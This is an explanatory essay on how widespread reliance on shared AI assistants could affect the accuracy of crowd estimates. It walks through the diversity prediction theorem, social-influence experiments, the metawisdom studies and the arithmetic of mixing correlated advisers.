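# Shared AI assistants and the accuracy of collective judgment

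## Why crowds can be accurate, and what a shared adviser changes

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a large group's average estimate to fall closer to the truth than most of its members' estimates do. In the standard example, the statistician Francis Galton studied a 1906 competition at an English country fair, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1 percent of the true weight. The fairgoers could judge only by eye, but someone with a similar question today may well ask an AI assistant first, meaning a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If a million people had to judge next year's rate of inflation and most of them asked the same assistant first, would their average judgment be better or worse than if each had guessed alone?

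### The arithmetic of an average

Three quantities are enough to frame the problem. *Crowd error* is the squared distance between the crowd's average estimate and the true value. *Average individual error* is the mean of the members' own squared errors. *Predictive diversity* is the mean squared distance of the members' estimates from the crowd's average, which statisticians would recognize as the variance. A simple identity, which the social scientist Scott Page popularized as the "diversity prediction theorem", connects them:

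crowd error = average individual error − predictive diversity

If the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 135, their average guess is 105 and the crowd's squared error is 25. Their individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 1,225, which average about 541.7. Their squared distances from 105 are 625, 25 and 900, which average about 516.7. The difference between these two averages is 25, the crowd's squared error. The identity guarantees only that the crowd will do at least as well as its members do on average, so one member can still beat the crowd, as the person who guessed 100 did here.

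The proof starts from the fact that each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over everyone, the cross term vanishes because differences from an average always sum to zero. The identity therefore holds for any set of numbers, including guesses that people copied from each other. For the same reason, it can't serve as a causal law. Nobody can increase diversity while holding individual error fixed, since both depend on the same guesses.

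The table shows the three guesses changed in different ways. In the last two rows, everyone hears an adviser's estimate and moves their guess 80 percent of the way toward it. That fraction is called the *weight on advice*.

| Case | Guesses | Average | Average individual error | Predictive diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses alone | 80, 100, 135 | 105 | 541.7 | 516.7 | 25 |
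| The highest guess gets wilder | 80, 100, 165 | 115 | 1,541.7 | 1,316.7 | 225 |
| An adviser suggests 100 | 96, 100, 107 | 101 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 1 |
| An adviser suggests 130 | 120, 124, 131 | 125 | 645.7 | 20.7 | 625 |

When the highest guess becomes more extreme, diversity more than doubles, but the crowd becomes less accurate because individual error rises by more than diversity does. The two advisers reduce diversity by the same amount, yet one makes the crowd more accurate and the other makes it much less accurate.

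The identity is easy to misread, even for people who know it well. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) criticizes a lecture in which Page inferred from the identity that a badly mistaken crowd must have low diversity. The identity implies only that individual error in such a crowd must be much larger than diversity, and diversity can itself be arbitrarily large. In Romaniega's two-person example, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 while crowd error rises more than fortyfold, from 0.0025 to about 0.106. Romaniega grants that Page makes the point correctly in a book, which warns against simply picking the most diverse group.

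There are real data on forecasts of inflation and similar quantities. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) analyzed the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and found that the crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasts were more diverse. Hard-to-predict periods probably produce both disagreement and mistakes, though a correlation can't settle that. Either way, disagreement among forecasters doesn't indicate that their average is accurate.

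### Noise, bias and the jury theorem

Whether a crowd benefits from its size depends on what its errors are made of. Part of each person's error is private noise: a misremembered figure, a hasty sum, an unusual shopping basket. The rest is bias, the part that people share and that doesn't average out as more of them join in. If the noise is independent from person to person, the expected crowd error is

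bias² + (variance of the private noise ÷ number of people)

Suppose private guesses about inflation have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average of 100 guesses then has a random error of about 0.2 points, and the average of a million guesses about 0.002 points. But if people guess one point too high on average, perhaps because they notice price rises more than price cuts, the average of a million guesses will also be about one point too high. Past a few thousand people, practically all of the crowd's error comes from this bias. Reia and Fontanari's data are consistent with this. The artificial crowds they assembled from unbiased forecasters beat most individuals in practically all forecasts, while the real crowds had only a moderate advantage.

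A biased crowd can still be "wise" in a relative sense. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a wise crowd as one whose combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member, and shows that crowds meet this definition under a wide range of biases and correlations. The paper also reanalyzes a study of sports bettors whose predictions the experimenters had deliberately skewed. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still outperformed its members. If a million people judge inflation and then set wages or vote based on the result, however, the size of their error matters more than whether they outperform a randomly chosen member.

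The classic result for yes-or-no questions is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely, so the best group size is one.

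The argument works by adding two voters at a time. They can change the outcome only when the existing majority is ahead by one vote. They then correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturn a right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². Correcting is more likely than overturning exactly when *p* exceeds one half. With *p* at 0.6, three voters reach the right answer about 65 percent of the time, and 101 voters do so about 98 percent of the time.

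This result depends on both conditions. At *p* = 0.4, the majority of the same 101 voters would be right only about 2 percent of the time. If all the voters repeat what they heard from one adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time, even with a million voters.

### When people see one another's estimates

Most experiments on lost independence have studied influence among peers. In the best known, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders on record for 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. They earned money for every estimate within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between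 rounds, they saw nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds for the last two.

Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the diversity of the students' estimates but left the crowd's error almost unchanged. (The researchers computed both on logarithms because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometer, but the average guess was 2,644.) The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates. Counting outward from the middle estimate, it took roughly one more person on each side to enclose the truth than in the groups without feedback. The students also grew more confident.

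The word "undermine" in the title is easy to misread, because the students' individual estimates became more accurate. By the identity, if diversity falls and crowd error stays the same, average individual error must fall too, and a later reanalysis of the data confirmed that it did. The crowd became less useful to an outsider, who would see a tight cluster of confident answers and take it for knowledge.

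Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017 in which influence also helped the crowd. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) gives the details. The team asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the candies in a jar. Of these, 1,040 worked in networks of 40. After making a first guess, they saw the average guess of the people they were linked to, revised, saw the new average and revised again. The other 320 revised twice with no information about anyone else.

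In the half of the networks where everyone had the same number of links, the spread of guesses shrank by 43 percent, the typical individual's error fell by 23 percent, and the group's average moved 10 percent closer to the truth. The average didn't improve in the groups without social information. People whose first guess was good tended to revise it less, even after the researchers accounted for how far it was from their neighbors' guesses, so the average moved toward the guesses of the better-informed. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size. However, a second experiment in the same dissertation, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce the gain. Individuals improved again, but the groups' averages ended roughly where they had started. Exchanging estimates seems to reliably make individuals more accurate, but it improves the group's average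 only sometimes.

The other half of the networks are closer to the case of the shared assistant. In each, one randomly chosen participant had far more links than anyone else, and the group followed that person. The error of the group's average fell by 43 percent when the central person's guess pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. Across all these networks, the error did not change reliably.

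Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether equal influence makes a group more accurate depends on the first guesses. When these roughly followed a bell curve, groups with evenly spread influence had smaller errors. When a few wildly high guesses distorted the crowd's unaided average, groups with concentrated influence did better, because a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers and can keep the average down.

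A signal that everyone sees can also go wrong through bad luck at the start. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions. Some participants saw the crowd's running consensus before they answered, and others saw nothing. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd's most popular answer was right 72 percent of the time without the consensus and 67 percent of the time with it. When the first three answers were poor, crowds that saw the consensus failed to recover, but crowds that saw only the three latest answers did recover. Results on numerical questions were mixed. Crowds that saw the consensus ranked lower against individuals who had answered alone than crowds that saw nothing, but their average relative error was slightly smaller, at 0.19 against 0.22.

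### An adviser consulted in private

In all of these experiments, people's errors became linked because they saw other participants' guesses, either directly or in summary. An AI assistant can link people's errors without any such contact. Two strangers who each ask it about inflation will lean the same way, and a pollster who interviews them separately will count one opinion twice, despite taking every usual precaution against herding. The Zurich students knew they had seen each other's answers, but two colleagues who consult the same assistant separately and then compare notes may well mistake their agreement for confirmation.

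The advice also comes from outside the crowd. In Becker's networks the figures in circulation were the participants' own, so the group could only end up at some weighted average of its first guesses. An assistant brings in a new number, possibly a much better one than most people would reach. If everyone hears the same figure and gives it the same weight on advice *w*, the crowd's bias afterward is

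(1 − *w*) × the crowd's own bias + *w* × the assistant's error

Suppose inflation turns out to be 3 percent, the assistant predicts 4 percent, and people move their estimates halfway toward that prediction. A crowd that would have averaged 5 percent now averages 4.5, and its crowd error falls from 4 to 2.25. A crowd that would have averaged 3.1 percent now averages 3.55, and its crowd error rises from 0.01 to about 0.3. Diversity drops to a quarter of its original value in both crowds, so people can't tell from the drop alone whether the assistant made their crowd more or less accurate. If the assistant had predicted 2 percent instead, the first crowd would have averaged 3.5. That is closer to the truth than either the crowd's original average or the assistant's prediction, because one was too high and the other too low. This is called *bracketing*, and it is the main way an imperfect adviser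 can greatly improve a crowd's accuracy.

With only one assistant, bracketing (estimates falling on both sides of the truth) has to come from the people themselves. The more closely they follow the advice, the less of their own error remains to offset the assistant's. With several assistants, bracketing can also come from the advice, provided that the assistants' errors differ and people spread themselves among them. The "metawisdom" experiments tested how people divide themselves when they can choose.

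## What the metawisdom experiments found

In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) tested how letting a crowd's members choose their own sources of help affects the crowd's accuracy. These sources, which they call *decision aids*, are pieces of information, framings or rules of thumb that people can consult before making a judgment, such as a graph of past inflation or a ruler photographed next to a bowl of candies.

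Crowds whose members chose among three aids were more accurate than crowds whose members received the same aids in equal shares. Atwell and Twyman named this effect *metawisdom*. This result does not imply that a population will judge less accurately if everyone relies on the single best aid, or on the single best AI assistant, and the experiments' data don't support that conclusion either.

The August 2023 version of the paper covers an inflation task and a candy task. A conference poster, Atwell and Twyman's *The Emergence of Metawisdom in Dynamic Information Environments*, adds a coin task. The abstract of Atwell and Twyman's December 2025 revision of the paper lists two estimation tasks, with 900 and 728 participants, and an inflation task with 1,956 participants across three rounds of data collection. The 728 matches the number of participants in the coin task, and 900 is the number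 of candy participants in 2023 minus the 398 who could look at several aids. The inflation and candy figures below are from the 2023 version, so they leave out the later rounds.

### Choosing an aid, then judging

Most research on crowds treats the estimate as the only decision people make. Atwell and Twyman's model has two stages. Each person first picks an aid, or several, or none, and then makes an estimate that depends partly on the aid. A crowd can do well or badly at either stage, so the model uses two measures, both of them differences between expected crowd errors:

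information effect = crowd error with no aids − crowd error with the aids assigned in equal shares

choice effect = crowd error with the aids assigned in equal shares − crowd error with free choice

Positive numbers mean improvement, and metawisdom is any positive choice effect. The information effect measures what the aids do when they are assigned at random. The choice effect is harder to interpret, because people who choose an aid may differ from those randomly assigned to it.

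Equal shares may seem an odd benchmark, since people rarely receive advice that way in real life. Atwell and Twyman considered showing everyone all the aids instead, but the order in which people see aids can affect their estimates, and people who see them all will probably pick and choose anyway. Atwell and Twyman also call the benchmark conservative, because if the aids' errors happen to cancel in equal shares, the equal-share crowd is already close to the truth and no pattern of choices can count as metawisdom.

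The benchmark can also be too easy to beat. One terrible aid lowers the equal-share crowd's performance, so a crowd that mostly avoids that aid can look wise without having found the best one.

### Inflation, candies and coins

For the inflation task, Atwell and Twyman recruited 960 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel. On December 8 and 9, 2021, the participants predicted the November inflation rate, which the government reported as 6.8 percent on December 10. Predictions within 0.15 percentage points of that rate earned a $2 bonus.

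One of the three aids was a text, the national summary from the Federal Reserve's "Beige Book", a regular report on economic conditions. It described widespread price increases and some easing, but gave no forecast. Another was a graph of a statistical forecast, which put November inflation at about 7.07 percent. The third was a chart of food, energy and other prices. All three also included a graph of inflation over the previous 24 months.

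People who saw no aid predicted 5.14 percent on average. Those given an aid at random predicted 8.66 percent, and those who chose one aid predicted 7.97 percent. Those who could view as many aids as they liked predicted 7.80 percent, though most viewed only one. Letting people choose one aid cut the crowd error from 3.47 under random assignment to 1.38, and allowing several cut it to 1.01.

However, the information effect in this task was negative. The crowd without aids had a crowd error of 2.75, so handing out the aids in equal shares made the crowd somewhat less accurate than giving people nothing. Atwell and Twyman write in their discussion that the assigned aids improved group estimates, but that holds only for the candies. The price chart caused most of the loss of accuracy, as people assigned to it predicted 11.25 percent on average. A more accurate aid also evidently doesn't always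 make its users more accurate. Those who saw the forecast averaged 8.13 percent, even though the graph nearly showed the right answer, while those who read the Fed's text averaged 6.61 percent without seeing any forecast.

In the candy task, 1,298 people estimated how many candies were in a photographed glass bowl that held 488. The *equation* aid gave the volumes of the bowl and of an average candy, so people had to guess only how much of the space was air. The *comparison* aid showed the same bowl, empty, beside a larger bowl known to hold 834 candies. The *scale* aid showed a ruler and a single candy, and it didn't help. People assigned it guessed 307 on average, compared with 313 for people with no aid. The average estimate was 430 when the experimenters assigned the aids, 527 when people chose one, and 536 when they could look at several.

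The coin task used a container of 866 coins and the same three kinds of aid. All 728 participants first guessed without help. Then 300 of them received a random aid, while the other 428 ranked the aids and had a 70 percent chance of getting their first choice, a 20 percent chance of getting their second and a 10 percent chance of getting their third. This lottery helps separate the effect of wanting an aid from the effect of using it. The 298 people who got their first choice had a crowd error of 1,156, compared with 2,220 for random assignment. Oddly, the 130 people who did not get their first choice did best, with a crowd error of 121.

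The table compares these crowds with crowds in which everyone used the same aid. The same-aid crowds come from the random-assignment groups, whose members did not choose their aid.

| Crowd error | Inflation | Candies | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2.75 | 30,685 | 116,204 |
| Equal shares of three aids | 3.47 | 3,422 | 2,220 |
| Free choice of one aid | 1.38 | 1,508 | 1,156 |
| Everyone on the most accurate aid | 0.04 | 283 | 537 |
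| Everyone on the aid that choosers preferred | 1.76 | 463 | 9,130 |
| Everyone on the least accurate aid | 19.83 | 32,584 | 67,636 |

For coins, the "no aid" figure comes from the first guesses of the 300 people who later received a random aid, and the "free choice" figure comes from those who got their top choice. The most accurate aid was the Fed's text for inflation and the comparison aid for candies and coins. People who chose an aid preferred the forecast for inflation and the equation aid for candies and coins, although for coins only 130 people preferred the equation aid, against 127 for the comparison aid.

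### When everyone uses the best aid

In all three tasks, the crowd error was smaller when every member used the most accurate aid than when members chose their own. Individual members were also much more accurate. For inflation, the average individual error was 1.48 among people assigned the Fed's text and 22.53 among people who chose their own aid.

According to Atwell and Twyman's 2025 abstract, metawisdom arises through the use of diverse aids, "not through widespread use of the aids that ..." This fits what people did in the 2023 data. Only 51 of the 290 people who chose one inflation aid picked the Fed's text, fewer than picked the price chart, which led to very poor estimates. But this doesn't show that they would have done worse if all 290 had picked the Fed's text. A crowd has metawisdom if it does better than it would with its members split equally among the aids, and it can do so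 while still doing much worse than if everyone used the best aid.

The people choosing an aid didn't know that a text without a forecast would be more useful than a graph with one. If everyone had used the aid that choosers preferred, the crowd would have done better than under free choice for candies, somewhat worse for inflation and far worse for coins. If everyone had been given the same aid, drawn at random, the expected crowd error for inflation would have been about 7.2, the average of the three aids' crowd errors. Dividing people equally among the aids gave an error of 3.47. Spreading people across aids therefore works as insurance for a population that can't tell good advice from bad. The same goes for AI assistants, since the most popular one isn't necessarily the most accurate on a given question.

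Atwell and Twyman argue that removing the least accurate aid, or nudging people away from it, can make the crowd's average less accurate. In the candy task, the true answer was 488. The 44 people who chose the scale aid guessed 311 on average, while those who chose the equation and comparison aids averaged 578 and 512. The low guesses partly offset the high ones, and the crowd averaged 527. If the 44 had been split evenly between the other two aids and had guessed like their other users, the crowd's average would have risen to 552. Even if all 44 had moved to the comparison aid, the average would have been about 548.

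The arithmetic is right, and it is a good example of bracketing. But it shows only that moving 44 people would have made this crowd, most of which used the equation aid and guessed too high, less accurate. It doesn't show that moving everyone to the comparison aid would have done the same. Even if everyone had used the comparison aid and averaged 512, as the people who chose it did, the crowd error would have been about 600, well below 1,508.

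The scale aid also affects the benchmark. If Atwell and Twyman had offered only the equation and comparison aids, an equal split between them would have produced an estimate of about 490, with a crowd error of about 6, based on the assigned groups' averages. The people who chose one of these two aids averaged about 553, with a crowd error of about 4,200, so their choices would have counted as a clear failure of metawisdom. A similar calculation reverses the result for coins. For inflation, choice keeps a small advantage without the price chart, with a crowd error of about 0.24 against 0.32. All these figures are calculated from the published tables, on the assumption that people would have used the remaining aids in the same way.

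### More accurate crowds were usually less diverse

Atwell and Twyman suggest that choice contributes to predictive diversity and doesn't tend to crowd it out. We can check this directly using the diversity column below, which is calculated from their published tables as the average individual error minus the crowd error.

| Crowd | Average individual error | Predictive diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|
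| Inflation, equal shares | 34.93 | 31.46 | 3.47 |
| Inflation, one free choice | 22.53 | 21.15 | 1.38 |
| Inflation, several aids allowed | 15.38 | 14.37 | 1.01 |
| Inflation, all on the Fed's text | 1.48 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Candies, equal shares | 64,316 | 60,894 | 3,422 |
| Candies, one free choice | 54,309 | 52,801 | 1,508 |
| Candies, several aids allowed | 65,559 | 63,266 | 2,293 |
| Candies, all on the comparison aid | 23,578 | 23,295 | 283 |
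| Coins, equal shares | 207,881 | 205,661 | 2,220 |
| Coins, got top choice | 192,919 | 191,763 | 1,156 |
| Coins, did not get top choice | 181,007 | 180,886 | 121 |
| Coins, all on the comparison aid | 41,265 | 40,728 | 537 |

Diversity fell in every crowd but one, compared with equal shares. In the inflation task, it fell by about a third when people chose one aid and by more than half when they could look at several. Crowd error also fell, because individual error fell by more than diversity did.

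Of the crowds in the table, only the candy crowd whose members could look at several aids was more accurate than with equal shares even though its members were less accurate on average. Its average individual error was 1,243 higher, but its diversity was 2,372 higher, so its crowd error was 1,129 lower.

The crowds that used only the best aid, the comparison aid, had by far the least diversity. Their members still disagreed a good deal, and estimates made with that aid had a standard deviation of about 153 candies. People using it had to work out a number themselves. An AI assistant that supplies the number would probably leave less disagreement.

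An aid's effect on individuals can differ greatly from its effect on a crowd. In the coin task, people assigned the equation aid had a higher average individual error than people assigned the scale aid (309,455 against 272,921) but a far lower crowd error (9,130 against 67,636). People who calculated from volumes gave answers that were far too high or far too low, while people with a ruler mostly guessed too low. The equation aid is therefore a worse choice than the scale aid for someone who wants a good estimate for themselves, but a better one for a pollster who will average hundreds of answers.

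### Which aids people chose, and who chose them

Free choice can change a crowd's average in two ways. It changes how many people use each aid, and it changes which people use it. The crowd's average is the sum, over all the aids, of

share of people using the aid × average estimate of those people

The middle column combines the averages from the random-assignment groups with the shares that people chose, to isolate the effect of the shares. Atwell and Twyman report the inflation figure, and the other two are calculations from their tables.

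| Average estimate | Equal shares | Chosen shares, assigned groups' averages | Actual free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (truth 6.8) | 8.66 | 8.68 | 7.97 |
| Candies (truth 488) | 430 | 475 | 527 |
| Coins (truth 866) | 819 | 882 | 900 |

For inflation, the whole gain came from people making better predictions with aids they had chosen than others made with the same aids assigned at random. Those who chose the forecast averaged 7.54 percent, against 8.13 percent for those assigned it. Atwell and Twyman take this as evidence of matching, meaning that people pick aids they are equipped to use. People's preferences among the aids contributed nothing to the gain, because they avoided the price chart somewhat and the Fed's text even more, and the two changes canceled.

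In the candy task, by contrast, the crowd benefited from people's choice of aids but was hurt by self-selection. Only 44 of 400 people chose the scale aid. If the people who chose each aid had guessed the same on average as those assigned it, this shift alone would have cut the crowd error from 3,422 to about 180, slightly below the 283 of the group that all used the comparison aid. But the people who chose the equation aid guessed 578 on average, compared with 510 for those assigned it, and people who chose the comparison aid also guessed higher than those assigned it. The crowd's estimate was therefore too high, and much of the potential gain disappeared.

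People who chose the equation aid were nevertheless more accurate individually than people assigned to it, with an average individual error of 63,771 instead of 87,076. Their guesses were less scattered but centered on a number that was too high. Matching people to aids can thus make individuals more accurate while making their group's average less accurate.

The coin task is the best test of matching because a lottery decided who got their first choice. Atwell and Twyman estimated that being allowed to choose an aid reduced an individual's error by about 21 coins and that getting the top choice increased it by about 14, but each estimate has a standard error of more than 20, so neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Using the comparison aid instead of the scale aid had a far larger effect, reducing the error by about 249 coins.

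Other evidence suggests that people know something about their own abilities. Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Making a Wiser Crowd*, found that crowds were more accurate when their members chose which questions to answer than when they had no choice. But knowing which advice will help with a question one can't answer is a different ability, and the coin data show no sign of it.

### Thousands of people, three true values

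The experiments involved about 3,000 people, but the published tables contain only three correct answers: one month's inflation, one bowl of candies and one container of coins. Adding participants would measure each aid's average effect on those three estimates more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the Fed's text would also outperform the forecast in a month when inflation was falling, or whether the equation aid would also raise guesses for a different bowl. The two extra rounds of inflation data in the 2025 revision should help if the true rate differed between them, but they cover only one kind of question.

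The evidence for metawisdom within each task is also uneven. For candies, Atwell and Twyman report that free choice made a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). The test they name compares the crowds' averages, 430 and 527, which certainly differ. But accuracy depends on how far each average is from the true count, and the first is about 58 candies too low while the second is about 39 too high. Those errors differ in size by about 20 candies, with a standard error of about 17 when calculated from the published spreads, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

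Both inflation averages are above the true value, so comparing them does test accuracy. The crowd that chose one aid was closer to the truth by 0.69 points (standard error about 0.43), and the crowd that could look at several was closer by 0.86 points (standard error about 0.40). This is moderate evidence that choice helped, stronger for the crowd that could see several aids.

The coin results are the weakest. The top-choice crowd was about 13 coins closer to the truth than the equal-share crowd, with a standard error of about 36. The groups also weren't equally accurate before anyone saw an aid. The people who would later get their top choice guessed 601 on average, and the people who would receive a random aid guessed 525.

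The people who didn't get their top choice had a crowd error of only 121, probably by luck. Their estimates were so scattered that even an unbiased crowd of 130 such people would have an expected crowd error of about 1,400. The aids they ended up with don't explain the result. If the users of each aid had matched the average estimate of the group assigned to it, their combined estimate would have been about 794, much further from the truth than the 855 they reached.

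Groups in which everyone used the best aid had an advantage over free choice of more than three standard errors for inflation, but their advantage for candies and coins was small enough to be chance. Convergence on the best aid therefore clearly helped in one task and showed no sign of harm in the other two.

An earlier set of experiments used many more questions and compared mixed crowds directly with uniform ones. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. They told some participants to rely on intuition and gave them seven seconds per question. They told others to reason carefully, with no time limit, and gave a control group unlimited time and no instructions. Keck and Tang then drew thousands of random crowds from these groups and averaged the answers within each crowd.

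In crowds of 48 people, the average estimate was off by about 88 years for careful reasoners, 82 for intuitive guessers and 79 for the control group. It was off by only 52 years when half the crowd were reasoners and half were guessers. The mixed crowds did better because their members' errors were less alike, not because the members were individually more accurate. Two careful reasoners tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, but a reasoner and a guesser did not. Mixing also helped in a second study, which asked for the probabilities of soccer results in 48 World Cup matches.

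A third study, with 3,695 participants, is the most relevant to what happens when everyone uses the best aid. People estimated strangers' weights from photographs, and careful reasoners were individually more accurate than intuitive guessers. Keck and Tang report that crowds mixing the two were still more accurate than crowds made up entirely of careful reasoners. But the researchers assembled the mixed crowds themselves, and none of the participants chose how to think.

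Atwell and Twyman's tables also imply that some mixtures of aids would have beaten the best single aid. On average, people assigned the Fed's text predicted inflation slightly too low, and people assigned the forecast predicted it too high. With those averages, a crowd with one person in eight using the forecast and the rest reading the Fed's text would have been almost exactly right. When people chose their own aid, more than half picked the forecast.

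## When a mixture of advisers beats the best one

Some mixtures of the Fed's text and the forecast would have beaten the text alone, because people who used one guessed too low and people who used the other guessed too high. The same reasoning applies to any set of advisers, including AI assistants.

### One question

Suppose each member of a large crowd adopts one adviser's answer, give or take some private noise. The noise averages out, which leaves

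crowd error = (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …)²

Here *s* is the share of people who use an adviser, and *e* is the amount by which that adviser's answer is too high (negative if it is too low). If people move only a fraction *w* of the way toward the advice, the crowd's unaided error enters the sum like that of one more adviser, with a share of 1 − *w*, and the other shares shrink so that the total is still 1.

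The sum in parentheses is a weighted average of the advisers' errors, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If every adviser's estimate is too high, no weighted average can be closer to zero than the smallest error, and the crowd does best when everyone uses the best adviser. A mixture can beat the best adviser only if some estimates are too high and others too low, which is called bracketing.

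When two advisers bracket the truth, some mixture of them cancels the error completely. If one is too low by *a* and the other is too high by *b*, the ideal share for the second is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). In the inflation task, people assigned the text guessed 0.19 points too low on average, and people assigned the forecast guessed 1.33 points too high. The forecast's ideal share is 0.19 ÷ 1.52, or about 13 percent, which leaves 87 percent for the text, the better aid. Any mixture with less than 25 percent forecast users would have been more accurate than an all-text crowd, but an equal split would have been three times as far from the truth as the all-text crowd.

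Anyone who knew the size and direction of both errors would already know the answer, so to judge a mixture in advance, people need to know how the advisers' errors behave over many questions.

### Many questions

Consider some assistants that are equally accurate and don't lean consistently high or low. Each one's errors have variance *v* across questions, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The expected crowd error is then the variance of the weighted sum above. Squaring that sum gives two kinds of terms. Each assistant contributes its squared share times *v*, and these add up to *Hv*, where *H* is the concentration index. Each pairing of two different assistants contributes the product of their shares times *rv*. Since the shares add up to 1, these products add up to 1 − *H*. Therefore

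crowd's error variance = v × (H + r(1 − H)) = v × (r + (1 − r)H)

The table applies this to three ways of dividing a population among assistants.

| Users' shares | Concentration index | Error variance at r = 0.2 | Error variance at r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one assistant | 1 | 1.00 *v* | 1.00 *v* |
| 60, 25 and 15 percent | 0.445 | 0.56 *v* | 0.87 *v* |
| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0.47 *v* | 0.85 *v* |

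At the low correlation, a market in which one assistant has 60 percent of users still removes 44 percent of the error variance that everyone would share under full convergence. At the high correlation, it removes only 13 percent, and dividing users equally would add less than 3 percentage points. Market shares hardly matter when correlation is high, because people who switch assistants mostly get the same mistakes.

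Even an unlimited number of equally popular assistants would leave an error variance of *rv*. With a correlation of 0.77, making the assistants less alike would therefore be more effective than spreading users among them. Lowering the correlation to 0.67 while keeping the 60/25/15 split would reduce the error variance from 0.87 *v* to 0.82 *v*, about twice the gain from equalizing the shares.

The formula also fits the identity that crowd error equals average individual error minus predictive diversity. Leaving aside private noise, the average individual error is *v*, so predictive diversity must be *v*(1 − *r*)(1 − *H*). Diversity is therefore zero if the assistants always make the same errors (*r* = 1) or if everyone uses the same assistant (*H* = 1).

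When all shares are equal, the result can be expressed as an equivalent number of independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) for *N* advisers with correlation *r*. Three assistants are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.2 at 0.77. At 0.77, adding more assistants never brings the equivalent number above 1.3.

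Having more companies in the market doesn't necessarily make their models' errors less correlated. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can yield several models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail. If the errors come from random choices made during training, retraining with different ones can help. But if a rare group of people is missing from the data, every model may misjudge the same members of that group, and only more data will fix the problem.

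The formula also assumes that the assistants have no consistent bias. If all of them tend to overestimate a certain kind of quantity, the crowd error increases by the square of their weighted average bias. Mixing assistants biased in the same direction can't bring that average below the smallest individual bias.

### Adding a less accurate adviser

When advisers are equally accurate, any mixture of them beats a single adviser unless their errors are perfectly correlated. It is harder to tell whether a mixture helps when it includes an adviser that is usually worse than the best one.

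The standard analysis comes from economic forecasting. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set according to its past errors. They found that the combination could have a smaller mean squared error than either original set.

Suppose the better adviser's errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of *B* and the worse one's have a typical size of *W*. If a share *s* of people use the worse adviser, the crowd's error variance is

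(1 − s)²B² + s²W² + 2s(1 − s)rBW

When *s* is very small, the *s*² terms hardly matter, and moving a few people to the worse adviser changes the variance by about 2*sB*(*rW* − *B*). This is an improvement only if

r < B ÷ W

For a mixture to beat the better adviser, when that adviser is 9 points too high, the worse one must on average be less than 9 points too high, though it needn't be too low.

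If two advisers have typical errors of 9 and 10, giving some weight to the worse one helps when the correlation between their errors is below 0.9. An equal split beats the better adviser only when the correlation is below about 0.79.

| Error correlation | Best share for the worse adviser | Crowd's typical error at that share | Crowd's typical error with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 43% | 7.32 | 7.37 |
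| 0.77 | 28% | 8.82 | 8.94 |
| 0.85 | 16% | 8.96 | 9.14 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 9.00 | 9.38 |

At a correlation of 0.77, the best mixture reduces the typical error by only 2 percent, from 9 to 8.82. When the advisers differ more in accuracy, their errors must be less correlated for mixing to help. If the better adviser's errors are half the size of the worse one's, a mixture can beat the better adviser only if the correlation is below 0.5. An equal split does so only if the correlation is below −0.25, meaning that the advisers tend to err in opposite directions.

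Davis-Stober and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people. The best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', ideally with a negative correlation, and may not be the most skilled candidate. They also find that combining judgments almost always beats picking the best member, unless that member can be identified with certainty. However, members of their crowds can be weighted by skill, while the AI assistants a population uses are weighted only through users' choices.

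Those choices may not produce a good mixture even if everyone is well informed. At a correlation of 0.2, 43 percent of the ideal crowd's members use the worse adviser, and each of them gives up some personal accuracy to improve an average they may never see. Someone who only wants a good answer should use the better adviser. If everyone does so, the crowd's typical error is 9 instead of 7.32.

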